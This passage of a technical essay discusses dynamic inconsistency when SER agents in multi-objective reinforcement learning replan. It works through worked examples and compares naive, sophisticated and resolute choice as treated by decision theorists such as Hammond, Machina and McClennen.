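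The proof assumes that the agent has the same options at h as when it first planned. In Space Traders, for example, the best deterministic policy is DI, but if the trader learned at planet B that it could randomise, it should teleport home about 15% of the time. That would keep the overall success rate at 0.88 and cut the mean travel time from 14.5 to about 13.2.

The second objective is the same as the third when P(h) = 1, because every episode then reaches h. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, P(h) = 1 at every point along the plan. The agent can then replan any number of times, provided it counts the rewards it has already received.

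The first objective can fail even when nothing is random. In White's problem with γ = 0.9, the product of the two returns is largest at (15, 15). One deterministic plan that achieves this takes the first action at steps 0 to 5 before turning to the second. But the problem has a single state and no end, so an agent that looks only at future returns faces the same problem at every step. If it chooses this plan each time, it takes the first action forever and its return is (30, 0), which gives a product of 0 instead of 225. After six steps, an agent using the second objective would take into account that it had already collected 14.06 of the 15 planned for the first return.

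Some users want the first objective for its own sake. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) look for a deterministic policy that maximises one reward from every state, subject to a probabilistic constraint on another. They say this problem arises in safety-critical robotics, and they warn that requiring a policy to be both deterministic and optimal in every state can make learning unstable.

### After the coin toss

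In the three-action example, the agent can toss its coin in the first step, which gives no reward, and act in the second. Suppose the coin selects the first action, which gives (9, 1). The agent now compares following the coin with taking (4, 4) or tossing again.

| Objective | Keep (9, 1) | Switch to (4, 4) | Toss again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from here on | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | log 25 ≈ 3.22 |
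| Return so far plus expected remainder | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | log 25 ≈ 3.22 |
| Whole episode | log 25 ≈ 3.22 | log 16.25 ≈ 2.79 | log 21 ≈ 3.04 |

The first two rows are identical because the agent has earned nothing yet. By either measure, the coin's result is the worst of the three options and another toss is the best. Another toss leads to the same position, so an agent with unlimited tosses never acts. If it can't toss again, it takes (4, 4) whichever way the coin fell. Its SER score is then log 16, although the plan it abandoned would have scored log 25.

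ESR also recommends (4, 4) here. Once no randomness remains, the expected total equals the actual total, so its utility is the quantity that ESR averages. The second objective therefore makes an SER planner behave much like an ESR agent by the last step.

The third row includes the episodes in which the coin lands the other way and the agent earns (1, 9). The overall average is (5, 5) if the agent keeps to the result, (2.5, 6.5) if it switches, and (3, 7) if it tosses again.

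An agent that tosses its coin only at the second step and acts on the result immediately has no opportunity to reconsider. This removes the conflict in the three-action example, where the even mix is also the best policy from the second step onwards. Waiting does not help when the randomness comes from the environment, or when the agent has to make its random choice at an earlier state.

### Replanning at planet B

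Space Traders has both features. Under the best plan, the agent teleports out with probability 0.8, takes the indirect route out with probability 0.2, and always comes back by the indirect route. This gives an expected return vector of (0.88, −11.2).

Suppose a ship arrives at B and applies the trader's goal again from there, choosing the fastest way home with a success rate of at least 0.88. If it teleports with probability q and otherwise takes the indirect route, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.15q, so it can set q as high as 0.8. From B, this mix has an expected return of (0.88, −2), compared with (1, −10) for the planned indirect route. The ship saves eight units of time on average and still appears to meet the requirement.

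If every ship does this, 88% reach B and 88% of those get home. The probability of success is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744, and the mean travel time is 0.2 × 12 + 0.88 × 2 = 4.16, so the expected return is (0.7744, −4.16). The trip is fast, but its success probability is far below the required 0.88, so its utility at the start is minus infinity.

Counting the return so far changes nothing, because it adds the same vector to every option at B, as with the thresholded learner. Under the third objective, the 12% of ships that failed on the way out count as failures, so the return leg needs a success rate s with 0.88s ≥ 0.88. This requires s = 1, so the ship takes the indirect route as planned.

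### The independence axiom

Both conflicts come from the way SER ranks lotteries. Expected utility theory assumes independence: if a person prefers lottery P to lottery Q, then mixing each with the same third lottery R, in the same proportion, should not change the preference. The argument for this axiom is that R contributes equally to both mixtures, so it should not affect the comparison.

SER ranks lotteries over return vectors by the utility of their mean. Suppose the utility of (x, y) is log(xy), and let P give (4, 4) for certain, Q give (9, 1) and R give (1, 9). On their own, P scores log 16 and Q scores log 9. Mixing each evenly with R reverses the ranking, because P's mean becomes (2.5, 6.5), which scores log 16.25, and Q's becomes (5, 5), which scores log 25.

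A replanning agent compares the mixtures before the toss and compares P and Q alone after it. In Space Traders, the common third lottery is the loss of the ship on the way out. Without that risk, the 80/20 mix of routes from B is better than the indirect route. With a 12% chance of loss added to both, only the indirect route meets the requirement.

ESR satisfies the axiom, which is why an ESR agent that tracks its accrued reward never has a reason to leave an optimal plan. Its score splits into two parts,

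E[u(G)] = P(h) E[u(G) | h] + (1 − P(h)) E[u(G) | not h],

and the agent's choice at h affects only the first. Whatever is best for the whole is therefore also best at h. Under SER, u applies to the sum of the two parts, so the best choice for one depends on the size of the other.

Some nonlinear utilities satisfy independence. For example, √(v₁ + v₂) ranks all mean vectors exactly as v₁ + v₂ does. The only continuous utilities that satisfy the axiom for all lotteries are weighted sums and increasing functions of them. With two objectives, the axiom forces the curves of equal utility to be parallel straight lines. A utility that violates independence causes no trouble in some problems, because they never present the agent with lotteries that it would rank differently later.

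### How inconsistent discounting differs

Dynamic inconsistency also has a more familiar cause, non-exponential discounting, in which the discount rate changes with the length of the delay. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that discount this way. Suppose a reward k steps away is worth 1/(1 + k) of its size. At the start, a reward of 10 at step 11 is worth 0.83 and a reward of 6 at step 10 is worth 0.55, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. At step 10, the smaller reward is worth 6 and the larger only 5, so the agent takes the smaller one. With exponential discounting, the ratio between the two values would stay constant, so the agent would keep to its plan.

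This reversal involves a single objective and no randomness. It comes from the passage of time, because the agent measures each delay from the present whenever it replans. The reversal in the three-action example comes from the outcome of a coin flip and can happen as soon as the coin lands. Space Traders has no discounting.

The remedies also differ. The discounting agent would keep to its plan if it measured every delay from the start of the episode, as the second objective does. Under SER, measuring delays this way is not enough to keep the agent to its plan.

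Restarting the discount clock when replanning can also lower the agent's utility in a multi-objective problem with a linear utility, if the objectives have different discount factors. Suppose the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and the utility v₁ + 2v₂. The best plan takes (0, 1) twice and (1, 0) from then on, for a utility of 8.1 + 2 × 1.5 = 11.1. An agent that restarts both discount clocks at every step always takes (0, 1) and gets a utility of 4.

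### Haviv's example and the revised limit

In operations research, the standard example of replanning under an expected-value constraint comes from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). Chong, Miller and Adaska restate it and propose an answer in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

From the starting state, the process moves with equal probability to a state y or to a group of states that it never leaves. In that group, the agent earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in "bad" states. At y, the agent chooses between action a, which leads to a group where it earns $10 per step, and action b, which leads to a group where it earns $20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The agent wants to earn as much as possible per step while keeping the expected share of time in bad states at or below 0.125.

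Evaluated from the start, action b gives an expected share of ½(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which exceeds the limit, so the agent must plan to take a. Once the agent reaches y, however, b gives a share of 0.1, which is within the limit, and twice the reward of a. The only optimal plan is therefore no longer optimal at y. The trader at planet B has the same problem, with probabilities of success in place of long-run shares.

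Chong and colleagues answer that the plan remains optimal at y for a different limit. If the agent reaches y with probability p, and the other branches have an average share f, an overall limit L leaves

(L − (1 − p)f)/p = (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05

for y. Action b breaks this revised limit and action a does not. In their terms, the process has "spent" 0.075 of the constraint on the way to y. The calculation is the third objective in the form of a constraint, since it fixes what happens on the other branches and works out what is left for this one. The same calculation at planet B turns the requirement of 0.88 into a requirement of 1.

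*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. The agent carries a constraint level as part of its state and chooses how the level changes on each branch, so that the changes average zero. In Haviv's example, the level rises from 0.125 to 0.2 on one branch and falls to 0.05 on the other. Dynamic programming on this larger state finds a policy that stays optimal from every later state and level. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) treats the remaining limit similarly for a broader class of risk measures. In both methods, the level or limit resembles the promised return vector described earlier.

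*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) attributes the inconsistency to a poor choice of state variable and restores consistency by using the probability distribution over states as the state. Carpentier and colleagues object that this distribution is generally infinite-dimensional, which makes the calculation impractical, and that the resulting policy has to be recomputed whenever the limit changes.

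### Whether lost branches should count

These methods keep the agent to its plan, but the revised limit at y depends on a branch the agent can no longer enter. Chong and colleagues suspect that Haviv would not accept their answer, and they give an example where it produces a strange result.

Suppose a person has a 1% chance of winning a lottery and wants the expected share of time they spend broke to be at most 0.3. If they lose and live prudently, the share is 0.2. If they win, they can save the money or squander it and go broke. Given that they would live prudently after losing, the revised limit after winning is 0.3 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.2. No share of time can exceed 1, so this limit doesn't constrain a winner, and the best plan is to squander the money. A winner who follows this plan knows they are about to go broke, but squanders the money anyway because winning was unlikely.

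Chow and Pavone give an equally odd example with a limit on variance. Variance equals E[C²] − E[C]², so it is a nonlinear function of two expected returns, cost and squared cost. In their example, the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy then incurs a further 10 in either case, so the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25. The other incurs a further 20 if the first step cost 0 and a further 10 if it cost 10, so the total is always 20 and the variance is zero. If the limit is below 25, only the second policy meets it. An agent whose first step cost 0 must then incur an extra 10 solely to match the episodes in which the first step cost 10. Chow and Pavone call such behaviour irrational.

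Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, states the principle behind this objection, which is that a scenario should not affect which decision is optimal once the agent knows it can no longer occur. He adds that a policy that violates the principle can still be carried out, and presents the principle as one more consideration when choosing a criterion.

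The principle rules out the third objective but doesn't determine which objective should replace it. The more general idea is that later stages should not change a policy designed at the first stage. Shapiro and Pichler (2016) call this idea "rather vague" in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, because one still has to choose what the agent optimises at each later stage.

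Two demands on replanning are that the agent should have no reason to change its plan and that its choices should depend only on its past and on what can still happen. The third objective meets the first demand but violates the second, while the other two satisfy the second but can violate the first. ESR meets both, but an SER criterion that violates independence cannot meet both in every problem.

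Haviv proposes applying the limit to every sample path (each individual run of the process). This rules out squandering, since a winner who goes broke violates the limit whatever the odds were. But Chong and colleagues point out that Haviv's original problem then has no solution, because half of all runs enter the group with a share of 0.2 whatever the agent does.

Chong and colleagues therefore suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, the limit of 0.125 would apply after actions a and b, but not to the branch that the agent cannot avoid. The agent then plans to take b and still chooses it at y, but the expected share over all runs is now 0.15. If 0.125 was a rule of thumb for prudent decisions, exceeding it does little harm. If the user needs the average itself to stay below 0.125, for instance because it determines total pollution, this change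 makes the agent consistent but doesn't meet the user's requirement.

### When the other branches are other episodes

Shapiro's objection is weaker when the same policy runs many times, as SER usually assumes. Suppose a trading company sends out 1,000 ships under the best plan. On average, 880 reach B and 120 fail on the way. A ship at B has avoided that failure, but it has still happened to other ships in the fleet. The company needs 880 successes, so every ship that reached B must return safely.

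Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) formalize this reading in *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem*. They study costs that include a nonlinear function of an expectation, and they make Bellman's equation hold again by replacing the state of one agent with the distribution of states across a population. For the trader, the population's state after the first leg is "88% at B and 12% lost", which contains the information that a single ship's state leaves out. The decision-maker in this model chooses the rule for the whole population.

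An individual episode that considers only its own contribution also has little reason to depart from the plan. Suppose the user's utility depends on the average return vector of n episodes. If the other n − 1 episodes average m and this one returns G, the utility is

u(m + (G − m)/n) ≈ u(m) + (1/n) ∇u(m)·(G − m),

with an error that shrinks like 1/n² for a smooth u. The episode's effect on utility is therefore nearly linear, and a linear criterion satisfies independence. If the other episodes follow the optimal plan, the weights are those of the supporting reward, under which every action in the plan is optimal.

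In the three-action example, suppose 100 other episodes average (5, 5) and the coin selects (9, 1) for this one. Keeping (9, 1) gives a utility of 3.2188, while switching to (4, 4) gives 3.2149. The strong preference for (4, 4) in the earlier table disappears because the other episodes keep the overall average nearly balanced even when this one returns (9, 1).

Near-linearity does not give the agent a reason to follow the coin, however. With weights of (1/5, 1/5), the returns (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the coin in one episode. If it ignores the coin in every episode and always takes the first action, the average return becomes (9, 1).

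The same problem arises when a plan exceeds its target. Suppose a more cautious plan returns 885 of the company's 1,000 ships on average, five more than it needs. If one ship at B teleports instead of taking the indirect route, it saves ten units of time and lowers the expected number of returns by only 0.15. About 33 ships could do this before the average fell below the target. But if all 885 do it, only about 752 return. When the same program controls every ship, a decision to replan changes the policy for all of them, and the third objective measures the effect correctly.

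Thresholds also weaken the near-linear argument, because a utility that falls to minus infinity at a success rate of 0.88 has no gradient there. Under the best plan, the share of successes among 1,000 ships varies around 0.88 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so roughly half of such series miss the target. To be 95% confident of meeting it, a company must aim for a success rate of about 0.896, which raises the mean travel time from 11.2 to about 12.6. If the threshold only stands for an exchange rate between time and successes, the argument works again. At the rate found earlier, 90 units of time per success, the indirect route from B is worth 80 and teleportation 76.5, so a ship at B keeps to the plan without taking any other ship into account.

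Replanning can be useful if the episodes can share information. Suppose all 1,000 ships make the outward journey together and 890 of them reach B. The company can then let 66 of them teleport home and still expect at least 880 successes. Here the company is responding to an actual surplus, whereas the earlier replanning ignored the ships already lost.

For any finite number of episodes n, the conflict disappears if the agent maximises the expected utility of the average return and tracks the running total. This is ESR applied to the n episodes as one long episode. With two episodes of the three-action problem, the agent can take (9, 1) in the first and (1, 9) in the second. It gets an average of (5, 5) without flipping a coin and never has a reason to reconsider. SER approximates this criterion when n is large.

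### What remains for a single run

None of this applies when there is only one ship and it makes only one journey. At B, the ship's planned route home is certain to succeed and takes ten units of time, although its owner asked only for a success rate of 0.88. The failed journeys that would bring the average down to 0.88 never happened.

What the ship should do then depends largely on why the owner set the threshold. If it was a rough way of saying that success is worth 90 units of time, the owner has a linear utility, which is reason enough for the ship to take the indirect route. If the owner values the outcome of this one journey nonlinearly, ESR is the better criterion, and an ESR agent that tracks its accrued reward has no conflict when it replans.

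An SER plan may also give a single run less protection than its owner expects. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a problem in which the best policy under an expected-cost budget spends twice that budget with probability ¼. If the constraint instead limits the probability of overspending, it gives an agent that has already exceeded its budget no reason to stop, because further spending does not change whether it has overspent.

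The conflict remains when the user cares about the probabilities themselves. Suppose two people need the same indivisible dose of medicine, and a doctor tosses a coin to give each an equal chance. After the toss, the winner is certain to get the dose if the doctor follows the result, whereas a second toss would again give both an equal chance. The situation arises only once, so there are no other episodes in which the loser wins. To follow the first toss, the doctor has to give weight to a chance the loser no longer has, and whether that is rational depends on one's view of keeping to a plan.

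## Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Decision theorists distinguish three ways an agent can handle dynamic inconsistency. A naive agent replans whenever it can and follows its newest plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will actually carry out. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even when it would choose differently if it replanned.

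Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* traces the naive and sophisticated agents to the economist Robert Strotz, who wrote in the mid-1950s about consumers whose tastes change over time. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice, most fully in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

Lotito compares the three with an example that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. A person is thinking of trying an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does any harm, and they would rather never start than become addicted. But once they start, they will prefer to continue. The naive person starts, expecting to stop, and becomes addicted. The sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. The resolute person starts and then stops as planned.

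Addiction changes what a person wants, so it is hard to believe that the person would stay resolute. But an SER agent keeps the same utility function throughout, and its choices change only because it averages over fewer branches when it replans.

### The three agents in Space Traders

Suppose that the trader may randomise and that, whenever it replans, it applies its required success rate of 0.88 only to the rest of the journey. The naive trader then abandons the best plan at planet B and, as calculated earlier, ends up with an expected return of (0.7744, −4.16), which misses the requirement.

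The sophisticated trader knows that it will make the same choice at B, a mix of routes that takes two units of time on average and succeeds 88% of the time. It therefore needs an outward leg that never fails, which means taking the indirect route from A. The trader's expected return vector is (0.88, −12 − 2) = (0.88, −14).

The resolute trader always returns by the indirect route, as planned, and gets (0.88, −11.2). The same comparison is possible for traders that are not allowed to randomise.

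| Trader | Randomising allowed | Deterministic policies only |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | (0.7744, −4.16), misses the requirement | DD: (0.81, −12.61), misses the requirement |
| Sophisticated | (0.88, −14) | ID: (0.9, −19.9) |
| Resolute | (0.88, −11.2) | DI: (0.9, −14.5) |

In both columns, the resolute trader's result dominates the sophisticated trader's. Judged from A, a sophisticated trader would accept a delay of up to 2.8 units of time to be able to bind itself with a lock on its return route if it may randomise, and up to 5.4 units if it may not. The resolute trader gets the same benefit without a lock.

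The thresholded learner described earlier, which also settles on ID, behaves like a sophisticated agent, although nobody designed it to.

In the three-action example, suppose the agent tosses its coin at the first step, acts at the second and cannot toss again. The sophisticated agent foresees that it will take (4, 4) however the coin lands. It would give up as much as one unit of each return to be bound by the coin, since that would reduce (5, 5) to (4, 4). It would give up the same amount to have a machine act on the toss before it could see the result, so seeing the result makes this agent worse off, even though it gives up nothing to see it.

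### Algorithms that behave like each agent

A planner that replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan behaves like the naive agent. In *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, Lesmana and Pun (2021) note that some researchers call the resulting policy "dynamically optimal". Lesmana and Pun set it aside because such policies are hard to interpret and generally lack theoretical guarantees.

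Their own method searches for the sophisticated agent's policy. They treat each time step as a separate player who controls only the current action and knows what the later players will do. A policy π is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating:

Qₜ(x, π(x)) ≥ Qₜ(x, a) for every time step t, state x and action a.

Qₜ(x, a) is the objective as judged at step t if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Backward policy iteration starts at the last step and works towards the first. At each step it evaluates the available actions, given the later players' current choices, and picks the best action. It repeats the pass until the policy stops changing.

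Evaluating the actions takes some care because the objective at one step is not the average of the objectives at the next. Suppose the agent's objective is a function G of the expected final result, gₜ, and there are no other rewards. The values then satisfy

Qₜ = E[Qₜ₊₁] + G(gₜ) − E[G(gₜ₊₁)].

The last two terms correct the ordinary average. For an agent that follows its coin in the three-action example, the average of the later values is log 9. The correction adds log 25 − log 9, which gives the right value before the toss, log 25. But following the coin is not an equilibrium, because the player at the second step gains by switching from (9, 1) to (4, 4).

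Lesmana and Pun argue that an equilibrium policy can be preferable to the plan that is best at the start. One of their reasons is that events in a random environment may differ from what the agent expected, especially over a long horizon. This is weak, because a policy already specifies what to do after each chance event in the model. The reason applies only if the model is wrong, but in a footnote they exclude risk and uncertainty in the environment from the robustness they claim.

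They also argue that there is no general tool for finding the best initial plan when Bellman's principle fails. Convex programming and the other methods described earlier largely fill this gap for SER with a concave utility. Their case is stronger when the agent cannot commit itself. If a later planner will judge only the rest of the journey whatever the designer does, the sophisticated trader at least meets its requirement, and the naive one does not.

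When a designer optimises a policy once and then runs it unchanged, the agent behaves like a resolute agent. Lesmana and Pun call an agent that plans this way a pre-committer. Equating the pre-committer with the resolute agent is an interpretation, and it overlooks the difference between being unable to replan and choosing not to.

### Being unable to replan and choosing not to

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens but fears their song will lure him into danger, so he has his companions tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* compares this with milder devices, such as a retirement fund that charges a penalty for early withdrawals. Odysseus removes an option from his later self, while the saver makes an option more expensive. A resolute agent keeps to its plan without doing either.

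Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, writes that Strotz suggested nobody could do this without a commitment device. McClennen and the economist Mark Machina both argue that people can do it without one.

A trained policy without a planner resembles Odysseus because it cannot reconsider. A resolute program has a planner and could act on a new plan for the return journey, but keeps to the original one. The two behave identically until something unexpected happens. Suppose the ship learns at B of a new route home that is as safe as the indirect route and takes six units of time instead of ten. The fixed policy ignores the new route, but the resolute trader takes it, because resolute choice rules out only changes of plan that have no basis in new information, and this route saves time without lowering the success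 probability of the whole journey.

Whether people can keep resolutions is partly a question for psychology. A software designer can choose what the planner maximises at each point, and the philosophical dispute is about which choice is rational.

### Hammond's case for ignoring lost branches

McClennen characterised the three agents by the conditions they violate, as Verbeek explains in *Justifying Rational Choice*.

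| Condition | Meaning | Agent that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | A plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable while the agent carries it out | Naive |
| Normal and extensive form coincidence | The agent aims for the same outcome whether it chooses a whole plan at once or decides step by step | Sophisticated |
| Separability | A continuation is acceptable exactly when it would be acceptable as a new plan from that point | Resolute |

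In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) argues that rational behaviour should depend only on its possible consequences. At any point in a decision tree, the agent should therefore consider only what can still happen. He shows that this view, applied consistently to all decision trees, implies the independence axiom and, with a continuity condition, expected utility.

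The main step in deriving independence from McClennen's conditions concerns an agent that prefers lottery P to lottery Q when these are its only options. Suppose a chance event comes before the choice, so that with probability p the agent chooses between P and Q, and otherwise it receives a third lottery, R. If the agent gets to choose, separability implies that it takes P, because R can no longer happen. Dynamic consistency implies that it planned to do so, and the coincidence condition implies that it would make the same choice if it had to decide in advance. It must then prefer "P with probability p, otherwise R" to "Q with probability p, otherwise R", as independence requires.

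An SER agent that violates independence, as in the earlier example with (4, 4) and (9, 1), must therefore give up one of the three conditions.

As Wakker describes it, Hammond's result is that dynamic optimisation works in sequential problems only if preferences in one-off choices essentially follow expected utility, which connects the result with Bellman's equation. A defender of SER can accept this result and still reject Hammond's view of rationality by arguing that the failure of dynamic programming is inconvenient but does not show that the user's goal is mistaken.

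### Machina and the mother with one treat

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up separability. An agent that violates independence does not value the branches of a decision separately, so making it ignore the other branches after a chance event assumes preferences it does not have. A risk that such an agent has already borne is over, but it can still reasonably affect later choices, just as what a person ate for lunch can affect what they order for dinner.

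In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose between them. She announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers a toss to simply giving the treat to Abigail.

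Suppose the mother maximises the product of the children's chances. The table shows her options after heads, first counting only the future and then counting the whole plan, in which Benjamin would have received the treat after tails.

| Option after heads | Chances from now on | Product | Chances over the whole plan | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abigail | (1, 0) | 0 | (½, ½) | 0.25 |
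| Toss again | (½, ½) | 0.25 | (¼, ¾) | 0.1875 |
| Give the treat to Benjamin | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |

Benjamin's argument uses the left half of the table. The mother can use the right half to answer that he has already had his chance, and that a second toss would give him three chances in four overall. On this view, she prefers to give the treat to Abigail given the toss that has taken place, so she does not have to resist temptation to do it.

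Wakker points out that this answer depends on what the mother would have done after tails. He calls holding that choice fixed, as in the table, "committed updating". His alternative, "strategic updating", rates each option together with the best choice on the other branch. Tossing again after heads then also scores 0.25 if she would have tossed again after tails, and giving the treat to Benjamin after heads scores 0.25 if Abigail would have received it after tails. The three options tie, so only the mother's announcement makes one of them right.

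Wakker proves that the resolute agent's choice always has the highest strategic value, so the two methods can differ only in how they rank the other options. That ranking matters if the planned option becomes unavailable. Suppose that in the three-action example the plan is to take (9, 1) after heads and (1, 9) after tails, but (9, 1) turns out to be unavailable after heads. If the agent will still take (1, 9) after tails, it should take (4, 4) after heads, for an average return of (2.5, 6.5). If the designer can revise the policy for both results, the agent should take (1, 9) after heads and (9, 1) after tails, which restores the average of (5, 5).

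### McClennen and the benefits of resolution

McClennen recommends the same behaviour as Machina for a different reason. Machina's agent prefers the planned action when the time comes to act. McClennen's agent may prefer another action if it considers only what lies ahead, but it keeps to its plan because it has decided to "treat evaluation at the initial decision point as dispositive of evaluation in the future" (quoted in Lotito).

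The main argument for resolute choice is that it gets better results. Verbeek illustrates this with a case that involves no chance. An agent can take B at once or wait and then choose between A and C. It ranks A first and C last when all three are available, but it will prefer C to A once B is gone. The naive agent waits and ends up with C, the sophisticated agent takes B at once, and the resolute agent waits and gets A. In Space Traders, the resolute trader needs 11.2 units of time to reach the same success rate that the sophisticated trader reaches in 14.

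McClennen describes resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* discusses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka that fits this description well. A billionaire will pay a person a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, the person intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. By the afternoon the money is already in the bank, so the person seems to have no reason to drink. Someone who foresees this may be unable to form the intention and so miss the payment. A resolute person drinks the toxin, and both the earlier and later selves are better off than if there had been no money and no toxin.

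Under SER, the later self may gain nothing from resolution. The resolute and sophisticated traders' return legs from B both meet the requirement of 0.88, but the sophisticated trader's is eight units faster, so a later self that considers only the return journey would prefer it. Only the self that makes the plan benefits from resolution, so the later self is closer to obeying the earlier self than to cooperating with it.

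This matters less for a machine that acts for a user. A ship's program at B has no interests to trade against those of the program at A, so the program should be judged by the standard that the user endorses. If the user wants a success rate of 0.88 for the whole journey, the resolute program achieves it in less time. But this argument does not apply to a user who, once the ship is at B, cares only about the rest of the journey, because it assumes that the user is committed to the standard for the whole journey.

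### Why a later self should keep to the plan

Several philosophers doubt that resolute choice is rational, because it may require an agent to act against its current preferences. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* lists Isaac Levi, Patrick Maher and Katie Steele among them. If the agent at B prefers to teleport, its earlier preference does not obviously give it a reason to do otherwise.

Verbeek also presents David Velleman's objection to the argument from success. On this objection, success is a suitable test for actions and plans, but using it to select the rules of rational choice is circular, because choosing rules by their results is itself a practical choice that requires such rules. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a way of choosing to be rational, and that any of the three agents can be rational in the right circumstances. His discussion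 covers only choices without chance. When chance is involved, one also has to specify the point from which to measure expected success, and the ship's evaluations at A and at B conflict.

Michael Bratman offers a different reason to keep to a plan. He argues that people rely on plans to achieve complex goals, so there is general rational pressure to stick to a plan that has nothing wrong with it. He also argues that an agent should consider how it will view its decision once the plan is complete. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Bratman has recently distanced himself from the idea that keeping to a plan in this way means acting against one's current preferences. There may instead be rational pressure to change those preferences. This brings him closer to Machina, whose agent wants to do what it planned.

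### Compromise and wise choice

Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, looks for a plan that the agent's later selves could accept. He treats each self as the part of the agent's mind that looks after a particular future decision, not as a separate person. Because the selves share a mind, they cannot bluff or hide their intentions, so cooperation should be easier for them than for rival players in a game. But each self will make only a limited sacrifice.

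Jaffray's procedure starts from a list of undominated plans and a tolerance, the largest loss that any self will accept. It then works backwards through the decision tree:

1. At each decision point, find the best continuation among the plans still on the list.
2. Veto every plan whose continuation is worse than this by more than the tolerance.
3. On reaching the start, choose the best plan that remains.

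A stricter version also drops all but the best continuation for each immediate action, which requires less computation. The procedure selects the plan that is best at the start if the selves will accept any loss, but it can end without a plan if they are too inflexible. Jaffray calls his proposal tentative.

In Space Traders, suppose the list contains the best plan and another undominated plan whose return leg is the mix that takes two units of time. The best plan returns by the indirect route, which takes ten, so a ship at B vetoes it unless the ship's tolerance is at least eight. With a smaller tolerance, no suitable plan remains, because every undominated plan that meets the requirement returns by the indirect route.

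The selves could still reach a compromise if they also considered dominated plans. With a tolerance of four, the self at B would accept a return leg of six time units, in which it teleports 40% of the time and succeeds 94% of the time. The trader could then teleport out with probability 0.43 and meet its requirement in about 12.5 time units in total. That is slower than the resolute trader's 11.2 but faster than the sophisticated trader's 14.

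Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, defends another intermediate policy, wise choice. Like the sophisticated agent, the wise agent predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them. But it bases these predictions on its present preferences, conditioned on the situation it may later face. That situation can include its past actions, what it might have done and the plan it adopted, so the wise agent gives up separability. Unlike the resolute agent, it does not assume that a sequence of decisions has the same solution as a single choice among whole plans.

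While still at A, a wise trader can take into account that 12% of ships fail on the way out under its plan, and it then prefers that a ship at B take the indirect route. If it predicts that it will act on this preference, it can adopt the best plan without expecting to act against its later wishes. Wise and resolute choice then lead to the same result, but only a resolute agent would keep to a plan it expected to disagree with later.

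Rabinowicz also asks whether wise choice is just sophisticated choice with a fuller description of the problem. He finds that it can be reduced to this, but with drawbacks and limits. In the mother's case, one could treat "Abigail gets the treat after winning the toss" and "Abigail gets the treat after losing the toss" as different outcomes. A reward of 1 for giving the treat to the winner would then make an ordinary expected-utility agent follow the coin, and Hammond's objection would no longer apply.

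The trader can do something similar by including the promised return vector in its state. If it is rewarded for keeping that promise, it has no reason to deviate at B. However, someone has to work out the best plan before specifying the promise. There is also a philosophical objection that if any fact about the past can count as part of an outcome, Hammond's principle no longer rules out any pattern of choice.

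### Where a plan starts and ends

Thoma grants that resolute choice can be rational and asks which decisions belong to the plan. Thoma's example comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague declined, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory seems to explain this. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If this function squares the probability and each dollar is worth the same, one bet has a value of

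−100 + (½)² × 300 = −25,

so the colleague should decline it. By the same formula, two bets together are worth −12.5, three are worth about 9.4 and a hundred are worth about 4,005. A sophisticated colleague who faces the bets one at a time declines them all, and would pay up to $4,005 to bind himself to accept them. A resolute one accepts them all for nothing.

But people face small risks throughout their lives. Thoma argues that a resolute agent should plan for all of them together, because each affects the value of the others. Under such a plan, the agent treats small risks almost as an expected-utility maximiser would. The colleague should then accept even the single bet, so the theory no longer explains the behaviour it was meant to explain. If the agent may instead decide how many choices to consider together, the theory can justify almost any behaviour and gives little guidance.

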